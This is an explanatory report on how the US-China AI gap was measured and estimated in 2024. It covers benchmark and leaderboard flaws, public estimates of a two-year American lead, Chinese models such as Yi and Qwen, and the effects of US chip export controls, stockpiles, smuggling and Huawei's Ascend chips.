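# What was publicly known about Chinese AI in 2024, and how claims about a race with China fared

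## What it means to be behind in AI

In 2024 some American officials, technology executives and writers argued that the United States was in a race with China to build advanced artificial intelligence, and that it had to win. A race advocate here means anyone who made this argument in public and drew policy conclusions from it, whatever their motives. The goal was often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some advocates said China was years behind, others said it was close behind, and others gave no figure. Much of the argument depended on how far apart the two countries were, but different ways of measuring that distance give different answers.

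### Models and what goes into them

The systems at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions.

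Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard design, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that works from outside the companies, estimates that the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's model Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on an academic exam, compared with 60% for the much larger Gopher.

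Companies release AI models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers send it questions through a website or a paid connection. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run, test and alter it. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, stresses that this kind of release cannot be undone. The difference matters for comparing countries because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American models at the frontier (the most capable models released anywhere at a given date) are closed. American laboratories can therefore examine the inner workings of the best published Chinese models, while Chinese laboratories can only put questions to the American ones and study the answers.

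### Four ways to state a gap

People most often measure how far behind a country is in AI by time. "China is a year behind" means that a Chinese model matches a capability a year after it first appeared in an American model. Epoch AI tracks this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than that.

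A gap can also be a difference in score on a single day. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, wrote that the top American model had 1,503 points on a public ranking in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. Scores are less objective than they look, because somebody has to choose the test. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project of the research fellowship SPAR, found a gap of 1.4% to 6.8% in February 2026, depending on the method.

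Compute is a measure of resources. It can mean the operations that went into one model or all the AI chips in a country, and people conflate the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that argues for safety rules, puts total American compute at ten times China's and equates that with a lead of one to two years, but does not derive the conversion.

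A country can trail on models but lead in how widely its people, factories and hospitals use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, the analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese models were several months or more behind and that Chinese policy aimed to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government, rather than to reach AGI. Recorded Future, a security company, expects use to decide who benefits from AI and considers it unclear whether China or the United States is ahead in use.

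Converting a gap in points into a gap in months requires an assumption about how fast models improve. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. A gap of seven points therefore equals fourteen months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

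The number of months by which one country trails another can depend on the test used. In an invented example, country A's best model becomes the first to score 80% on a written exam in January of year one. In November, a newer model from A becomes the first to reach 1,200 points on a ranking built from users' votes. The following March, a company in country B releases that country's best model so far, which scores exactly 80% on the exam and 1,200 on the ranking. B is then 14 months behind on the exam and four months behind on the ranking.

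| Yardstick | A gets there | B gets there | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on the exam | January, year one | March, year two | 14 months |
| 1,200 points on the ranking | November, year one | March, year two | 4 months |

The arithmetic is correct in each case. B's company may have worked harder on conversation than on exam subjects. If A's newest model now scores 86% on the exam and took five times the compute to train, then "six points behind" and "a fifth of the compute" also accurately describe the two countries on the same day.

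In real comparisons, too, the size of the gap depends on the tests used. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model was level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was level with one about eight months old. CAISI's figure is harder to dismiss because CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, but the figure still depends on which tests it chose.

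### How an exam and a vote become numbers

Companies in this period quoted MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) more than any other fixed test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The tester gives the model up to five sample questions with their answers, then a new question with four options. The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Guessing yields 25%, people without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would get about 89.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, which left later models little room to show that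 they were better.

Chatbot Arena compares AI models using visitors' votes rather than an answer key. A visitor types any request and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

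Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents, so the site uses all the votes together to estimate a strength for each model. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), and the site chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. It then rescales them like chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the 39 points between the American and Chinese leaders in March 2026 mean that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Small differences are mostly noise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

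### Where the numbers mislead

Questions from public benchmarks can leak into training data. Students collected MMLU's questions from free websites, and developers train their models on the web. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French models, reports that an educational site had posted much of the electrical engineering section with answers and explanations, and that the site's pages ended up in a dataset that other developers trained on. The extent of the problem is uncertain. OpenAI estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) found 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions online together with their answers. The two figures measure different things, since a question can be online without being in a given model's training data.

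Testing models on new questions is a better way to find out. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 fresh problems to match a well-known public set, and checked that people found the two about equally hard. Some models did up to 8% worse on the fresh problems. The American Phi and French Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, and the Chinese Yi family did too, to a lesser extent. Models at or near the frontier showed almost no drop. Leakage is therefore not limited to Chinese models, but it seems to raise the scores of trailing models more than those of leading ones, in which case old public questions make the gap look smaller than it is. Companies' own figures should also be discounted. Across 194 pairs of scores that SPAR's project compared, developers reported results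 5 percentage points above independent ones on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

Votes have a different weakness, since people like long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran Chatbot Arena, recalculated the rankings with length and formatting as separate influences on the vote. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, dropped from 6th place to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, rose from 6th to 4th. Length accounted for most of the effect. The correction is rough, because an answer is sometimes longer because it is better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* adds that Claude lost votes by refusing requests.

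The site's policy also let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and their direct count covers only early 2025. The mix of languages also affects comparisons with China. Chiang and colleagues report that 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, so performing well in Chinese did little to raise a model's overall ranking.

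A third kind of error comes from the choice of model to compare against. A company's claim that its new model "matches GPT-4" is ambiguous, because OpenAI sold several models under that name. On the LMSYS ranking of August 2024, a version from November 2023 stood 16th and one from April 2024 stood 11th, while the newer GPT-4o stood 5th. A company that matched the original GPT-4 in May 2024 had reached the frontier of March 2023. The date of the comparison also matters, because a lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model and then grows until the follower's next release.

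All these measures cover only released models, because outsiders cannot test any others. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the measured lag behind o3 can differ by almost four months depending on which date is used. OpenAI also had the model before announcing it. Outsiders can only guess how long companies in either country keep finished models private.

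### Why the size of the gap mattered

Race advocates based their policy recommendations on how far they thought America was ahead of China. Someone who believed that it led by years could argue for protecting the lead by guarding the laboratories against theft and using export controls to keep the best chips out of China. Someone who believed that it led by months could argue for building data centers faster and postponing whatever slowed the laboratories down.

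The advocate concludes that the matter is urgent whichever estimate of the gap is used, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on the estimate alone. Both versions also assume that getting there first brings a large and lasting advantage. Astral Codex Ten describes a case where it would, in which American models become superintelligent while Chinese models are still approaching that point, and a Chinese lead in robots and drones no longer matters much. If the benefits go instead to whoever uses AI most widely, a lead of a few months in models matters little, and even a lead of a couple of years might not matter much.

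A large lead is also an argument against haste, because the leader can use some of it for testing. If the leader is two years ahead and a safety rule delays it by three months, it will still be 21 months ahead. This shows only that the leader can adopt the rule and stay well ahead, not that the rule is good. Even a leader with a short lead can adopt safety rules if they are cheap. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the American bills of 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training, and that the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1%. Together they would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If each factor of ten is worth one to two years, that would shorten the lead by between three and six days.

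That estimate covers only the financial cost. A rule that makes companies wait shortens their country's lead by the length of the wait, however little it costs, and whether the country is still ahead afterward can depend on the measure used. If country A from the example above orders a single six-month halt for testing while B continues at its old pace, A will still be eight months ahead by the exam when the halt ends, but two months behind by the ranking.

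## Estimates of a two-year American lead, December 2023 to May 2024

Between December 2023 and May 2024, an American cabinet secretary, the chairman of a Chinese technology company and a former head of Google each put the American lead over China at about two years. None explained how they arrived at the number, so readers have to infer what it meant from the rest of their remarks.

### Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt

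"We're a couple of years ahead of China," US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo said at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’*. She promised to deny China the most advanced American technology so that it could not catch up. Her department administered the export controls on AI chips, and she spent much of the speech asking for money to enforce them. The bureau in charge had a budget of $200 million, the same as ten years earlier, an amount she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets.

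It is unclear what Raimondo thought China was a couple of years behind in. In the longer quotation in Asia Financial's *Raimondo’s Nvidia Chip Warning, Vow of Firmer Curbs Irks China*, she mentions American leadership in artificial intelligence, then in advanced semiconductor design, and then gives the figure. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) presented her request as a way to stop China from catching up on semiconductors. A country can lag by quite different amounts in chip design and in models, and she gave no reasons that would show which she meant. The figure suited her request, since a lead of that size is worth protecting and possible to lose, but that doesn't make it wrong. She presumably saw intelligence that the public did not, but she cited none.

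Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company that also develops the Qwen models, gave a more specific estimate. He was speaking in a podcast interview, published on 3 April 2024, with the head of the fund that invests Norway's oil wealth. *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI ‘By Two Years’* (Sun, 2024) quotes him as saying "I think today we're probably two years behind the top models", but its opening sentence says "at least two years". *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’* (Le, 2024) has "possibly" instead of "probably" in the quotation. In all three versions Tsai was comparing AI developers or their models, and he named OpenAI as the company that had pulled ahead.

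Both articles linked the two years to American chip restrictions. Tsai said that the rules of October 2023 had "definitely affected" Chinese companies, including Alibaba's cloud business. But he said that companies had stocked up on chips beforehand and could keep training language models for another year or 18 months. He added that running a finished model took less powerful chips. If he was right, those rules account for little of the gap that already existed in April 2024. They would matter more once the stock ran out, which he estimated would be between April and October 2025. In the long run he expected China to make such chips itself.

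In November 2023 Alibaba had cancelled plans to make its cloud unit a separate company, blaming the chip rules, and it stood to gain if Washington relaxed them. But Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) discloses that the interviewer's fund held $3.5 billion of Alibaba shares, and an executive has little reason to tell a large shareholder that his industry is further behind than it is. Alibaba also trained its own models. Tsai's estimate seems the most informative of the three, although he hedged it.

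Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave the largest figure. On 7 May 2024 he told Bloomberg that America was ahead by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. He was at a Washington conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, his own initiative on rivalry with China.

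In interviews at the time, Schmidt gave four causes for the gap:

- China was short of advanced chips.
- There was less Chinese than English text to train models on.
- Foreign investment and venture capital in China had fallen.
- Chinese companies concentrated on profitable applications and neglected the general-purpose systems underneath.

Schmidt gave chips the most weight. Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, report his view that China was ready to win if it could get the hardware. The point about text is weaker, because Chinese companies can train on English, and several did. The point about money had some support. Chandler and Gordon (2024), in *The one key difference between the U.S. and China*, wrote that Chinese start-ups trailed American ones in both technology and fundraising, though investors valued four of them at more than a billion dollars each.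 All four causes are reasons to expect a gap, but they don't establish that it was two or three years.

Schmidt was a race advocate, since he based policy recommendations on the estimate. "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up," he said, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. The mistake he warned against was regulating too early. He expected some regulation within ten years to address possible harms, but thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough for now. He did not explain why such a long lead left no time to regulate sooner.

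Schmidt had financial ties to both American and Chinese AI. He had invested in Anthropic, which would benefit from light regulation. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that in 2019 his foundation put $17 million into a fund that supplied money to a Chinese investor with many AI holdings. It's hard to say which way these interests would bias his estimate. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that by November he was saying the chip limits had worked only "for a while".

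### Warnings inside China

On 13 March 2024 Li Qiang, China's premier, visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute. State television broadcast some of the slides presented to him, and the South China Morning Post described them. They listed "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", because most Chinese language models were built on Meta's open-weight Llama models. They also listed problems with Chinese-made chips, which came in dozens of kinds, each with its own software. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them was "very unstable". According to CGTN (2024), a state broadcaster, Li called for aiming at the world's advanced level.

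Mendoza (2024), writing for the news site Semafor, attributed the warning to researchers at the Academy, but that is doubtful. State television did not say who wrote it, and the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a start-up that worked with the Academy and confirmed that it was present. Zhipu told the newspaper that it had already built a 100-billion-parameter model, so a complaint that most of the industry relied on Llama would have made it look good. Anyone asking a premier for support also has a reason to emphasize weaknesses. The remark about unstable training is harder to explain by these motives, because it describes a specific technical problem that Zhipu was in a position to know about.

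The slides, as reported, gave no estimate of the lag in years. They were about dependence, which is separate from lag, because a company that copies a foreign design can still be close behind its rivals.

Zhao Hejuan, the founder of the Chinese technology publication TMTPost, argued in May 2024 that measuring the gap in years was a mistake. In a speech published in *TMTPost CEO*, Zhao (2024) disputed a belief she called common in China, that the gap was only one or two years. People believed this because Chinese companies had produced something similar within about that time after the releases of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Zhao replied that this interval depends on when the leader releases things. Her example was GPT-5, which did not yet exist. She thought China might not develop anything similar in ten years without OpenAI's example to follow, but might need two or three years to match GPT-5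 once OpenAI released it.

She thought China was weak at the second because it had about a fifth as many top AI researchers as the United States, little usable data and no mature data market. The headline above her speech says China was ten years behind, but the speech contains no such estimate, only the GPT-5 example and a remark that ten years would hardly be enough to build up what was missing.

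Zhao's distinction is sound. If American companies keep releasing models that others can study, the relevant figure is the time China needs to follow. If they stop, the figure for what China could do alone matters more, but it is nearly impossible to check because the Chinese industry has already seen GPT-4.

### The models people could test

The best-known case of reliance on Llama was Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model from 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. TechNode (2023) put the company's value at $1 billion after a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit. Soon after Yi's release in November 2023, a developer posting as ehartford on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, pointed out that its architecture was identical to Llama's except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model). He asked the company to restore the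 usual names so that existing software would work with Yi. 01.AI agreed, apologized and called the renaming an oversight.

In February 2024 the *New York Times* used the episode as evidence that Chinese AI depended on American technology. But a model "built on Llama" may start from Meta's trained parameters, in which case it inherits most of Llama's ability, or it may copy only the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) and have new parameters trained from scratch. 01.AI reports in *Yi* (2024) that it did the latter, using code based on Llama's and 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text.

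EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, defended 01.AI. It argued that nearly all language models share the same basic architecture, and that Meta had invented none of the main changes in Llama 2. One of them, a method for tracking the position of words, came from researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology. Meta had not released its training data or training code, which are the harder parts to reproduce, so 01.AI had to build its own. The remaining complaint is about credit. An entrepreneur quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* compared naming the source of a design to citing a research paper.

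01.AI claimed that Yi-34B came close in ability to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, which would put it about a year behind. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. 01.AI chose the model's size to let it run on a consumer graphics card, so Yi-34B is poor evidence of the best a Chinese company could do.

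DeepSeek, a laboratory funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released a model with 67 billion parameters in the same month. Its paper reports that the model beat the largest Llama 2, especially in code, mathematics and reasoning, and that the chat version beat GPT-3.5 on open-ended questions.

In February 2024 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen1.5. On two tests in which a language model grades the answers, the 72-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The team said the model still trailed GPT-4 Turbo significantly. A 110-billion-parameter version followed in April, and Qwen described it as competitive with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had just come out. Chinese models were close to the best American open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. Qwen made all these comparisons itself, but outsiders could repeat the tests.

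Stanford's AI Index for 2024 counted 61 notable models from American institutions in 2023 and 15 from Chinese ones. The South China Morning Post reported more than 200 Chinese language models on the market, so the result depends heavily on what counts as notable. The four-to-one ratio also does not measure a lead in time, since a country could produce few models and still have the best one.

### What a two-year lag would have meant

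If China had been two years behind in released models in May 2024, its best model would have been no better than the best American model of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The developers' results point to a shorter lag. If the best Chinese models were better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4, the lag by Epoch AI's method runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which makes it about nine months when Raimondo spoke and about fourteen when Schmidt did.

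Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, gives a lag of about 20 months in April 2024, which is closer to two years. Tsai and Schmidt may also have been allowing for better models that American companies had not yet released.

The figure could also have been a forecast of how long China would take to match GPT-4. In that case it implied that no Chinese model would do so before about March 2025, or March 2026 at the upper end of Schmidt's range. Anyone could test this as new Chinese models came out.

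## Chip export controls and estimates of their effect

Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt all linked China's position in AI to its supply of chips. Most of the important chips came from Nvidia, an American company whose designs TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. In October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, the United States issued three main rules to keep the best of these chips out of China. After each of the first two, Nvidia sold China chips adjusted to fall just within the limits.

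### October 2022: computing speed and connections

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip crossed two thresholds at once. The Bureau said it would deny most license applications by default.

One threshold was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. The other was for computing speed, and a chip met it with a score of 4,800 or more. The Bureau calculated this score, now called total processing performance, by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by their bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it does less precise arithmetic. In the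 Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the computing threshold. The H100's interconnect runs at 900 gigabytes per second, so the chip exceeded both thresholds. The H800 computes at the same speed and so has the same score, but Nvidia cut its interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second. That put it below the interconnect threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a license.

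The slower connection was a handicap because companies train a large model on thousands of chips that keep exchanging intermediate results, and chips with slower connections spend more time waiting for data. But programmers can avoid much of the wait by having each chip calculate while the data travels.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how officials missed this. They had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. But Nvidia builds redundancy into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture by blowing tiny fuses. It used these fuses to slow the interconnect on the A100, the H100's predecessor, and sold the result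 as the A800. The H800 took a little more engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it changed the rule.

### October 2023: performance and density

The second rule dropped the interconnect test altogether. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), crossing either of two performance thresholds was now enough. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, worked through the details. A data center chip needs a regular license if its total processing performance is

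- 4,800 or more, or
- 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. It separates modern chips from older ones that need more silicon to do the same work. According to CSET, officials worried that buyers would wire together large numbers of weaker chips, but a low limit on speed alone would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued products.

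The H800's score of 15,800 now disqualified it, whatever the speed of its connections. Mui's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* quotes Nvidia's list of affected products, which included the A800, the H800 and even the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 148 by the bit length, 16, gives a performance score of 2,368 under the rule. Dividing that score by the processor's area, about 814 square millimeters, gives a density of 2.9. The rule also had a lower tier, in which an exporter had to notify the government and wait for an answer. That tier began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring above 1,600. The H20 is about 1% below the first threshold and 9% below the second.

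| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License | License |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | License | License |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H800 had the H100's computing speed but a slower interconnect, the link between chips. Nvidia made the opposite trade-off with the H20 because the export rules no longer limited the interconnect. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it has the same interconnect and more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. It is therefore poor for training but good for inference, the running of a finished model, because a chip doing inference spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

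Renting was another gap in the rule, besides the H20. The rule stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips for their subsidiaries abroad, but CSET noted that they could still rent time on the same chips from American and other foreign cloud companies. The Bureau asked the public for comments on the problem but took no further action.

### December 2024: memory and tools

The third rule was meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and 140 organizations added to a list of restricted buyers. The rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Makers of advanced AI chips depend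 on these stacks. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* puts the memory threshold, again a density, at more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

Du, Liu and Qin (2024) reported in *Why the U.S. Is Targeting AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule's timing and breadth shocked the chip industry, although it had expected a rule. Huawei, the main target and China's leading designer of AI chips, had plenty of warning about the memory restrictions. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, and industry sources told CSIS that Huawei stockpiled enough memory to meet at least a year of its expected needs. Much of it came from the South Korean company Samsung, possibly through shell companies. The rule still allowed sales of the H20.

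### Legal purchases and stockpiles

Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips while exports were still allowed. The *Financial Times* reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of these rules. Only four other Chinese companies had as many. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, when the A800 and H800 were legal. That total includes chips with little use in AI, and there are no precise public figures for the H800.

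The main estimate of H20 sales came from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell more than a million of the chips to China that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gives a price of $12,000 to $13,000 each, which implies sales of at least $12 billion. The forecast seems to have been about right. CSIS cites reports that a million shipped, and Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

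An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, and a well-run cluster can realistically sustain 40% of its chips' rated speed in training. At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 A100s would take about six and a half months to perform the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that went into the original GPT-4. About 7,000 H800s or 46,000 H20s could do it in three months. These figures leave out failed runs, preliminary experiments and the chips needed to serve customers. Still, five Chinese companies had enough hardware in 2022 for a training run of that size, so a shortage of chips is a weak explanation for China's failure to match GPT-4 during 2023. It is a better explanation for any failure to keep up with later models that took many times more compute.

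Tsai estimated in April 2024 that companies had enough chips for another year or 18 months of training, which fits these numbers but may have been low. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said in 2025, in remarks reposted on the forum SemiWiki, that his company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models. He explained that Tencent had found it could get good results from smaller clusters than American companies thought necessary.

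### Smuggling and rented computers

CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Buyers had little reason to break the law for an H100 when an H800 was nearly as good. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations were running by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters from The Information, a technology news site, interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. Each provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

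Eight networks at $100 million each add up to $800 million, or about a fifteenth of the expected sales of H20s. This is a minimum, because it covers only smugglers who were willing to talk to a reporter, and each may have sold far more. Inspections were a weak check on smuggling. In December 2024 The Information reported that some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, which they showed to inspectors.

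Nvidia's billing figure for Singapore is also easy to misuse. Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year but the shipping address for only 2%. Most of the chips billed there therefore went elsewhere, but this doesn't show that they went to China, since many multinational companies pay their bills through Singapore. Singapore did arrest three people in early 2025 on suspicion of helping to move chips to China.

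In late 2024 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, guessed that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Citing anonymous sources, the firm later broke this down into at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and said DeepSeek also had 10,000 of the older A100s. Most of the Hoppers would be the slower H20s, so in computing speed the total equals about 24,500 H100s. The H100s would be illegal, which gave DeepSeek a reason to hide any it had. But CSIS thinks DeepSeek probably did train its main models on H800s, as it claimed, because its engineers put so much work into getting around slow connections between chips.

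There was no comparable estimate for rented computing, which leaves fewer traces. No chip crosses a border, and renting was mostly legal.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's best alternative to Nvidia was Huawei's Ascend 910B. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 of them in 2024. Patel told the *Financial Times* that the 910B was better than the H20 on paper, but that in practice the H20 was "a decent bit ahead" because of its memory (also published in The Irish Times as *Nvidia set to make $12bn from AI chip sales in China*, 2024).

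SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, makes Huawei's chips. American pressure had kept SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that its foreign rivals use to print the finest circuits, so it relied on an older method. Chipmakers print many copies of a chip, called dies, on each silicon wafer. CSIS calculated that about 80 of Huawei's Ascend dies fit on a wafer, and a source told it that only about 16 of these worked fully, a yield of 20%. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of 40%. CSIS's sources disputed this, and CSIS suggested that the higher figure might include dies that worked at reduced speed. For comparison, Nvidia's yield from TSMC on a similar process was about 41.5% in 2020.

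A low yield is expensive, but it does not by itself explain why Huawei sold so few chips. SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month by this method. At 16 good dies per wafer, it could have made all 550,000 processors in under two months if it had made nothing else, but it also had to make other chips, including processors for Huawei's phones.

Besides SMIC, TSMC had also made Ascend dies, in violation of the export rules, for shell companies acting for Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, joins two such dies, so this was enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after losses in assembly. This figure was not public in 2024, and anyone who judged Huawei's chip supply by SMIC's output that year would have badly underestimated it. Under the October 2023 rule, manufacturers were supposed to investigate customers whose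 designs combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. CSET expected this to make evasion much harder, but noted that manufacturers had to rely on what customers told them about a chip's performance.

Huawei's weakest point was probably software. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei employees found the Ascend software "difficult and unstable to use". DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and got about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, but considered it unattractive for training. The slides that Li Qiang saw in March 2024 included a similar complaint, that training large models on Chinese chips was very unstable.

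### Why nobody could add it up

These estimates cannot be added up to a national total, because they count different things. Even a sum of the two main legal sources of new chips in 2024 is rough. A million H20s have the computing speed of about 150,000 H100s. A 910C has two dies and a 910B has one, so if a 910C is worth 60% of an H100, a 910B is worth about 30%, and 550,000 910Bs would equal about 165,000 H100s. Together, the two sources would equal about 315,000 H100s. The largest American cluster in early 2025, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000.

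But this method makes a 910B worth two H20s, and Patel, drawing on buyers' reports, thought the H20 was the better chip. The 60% applies only to inference. The calculation also leaves out the H800s from the year before and all smuggled or rented chips. A country's chips are useful for training a frontier model only if one company has tens of thousands of them in one place. An analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concluded that China's shortage came more from idle chips in small and medium-sized data centers than from a lack of chips overall.

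### What Chinese executives said

Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, made the best-known statement about the controls' effect in July 2024. When a Chinese interviewer asked whether he planned to raise money, he said he had no short-term plans to do so. Money had never been the problem, he said, and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. There is good reason to believe him, since he wasn't lobbying anyone and this is not the sort of thing a founder says to impress customers. He also said in the interview that Chinese companies lacked two things they needed to innovate, confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people.

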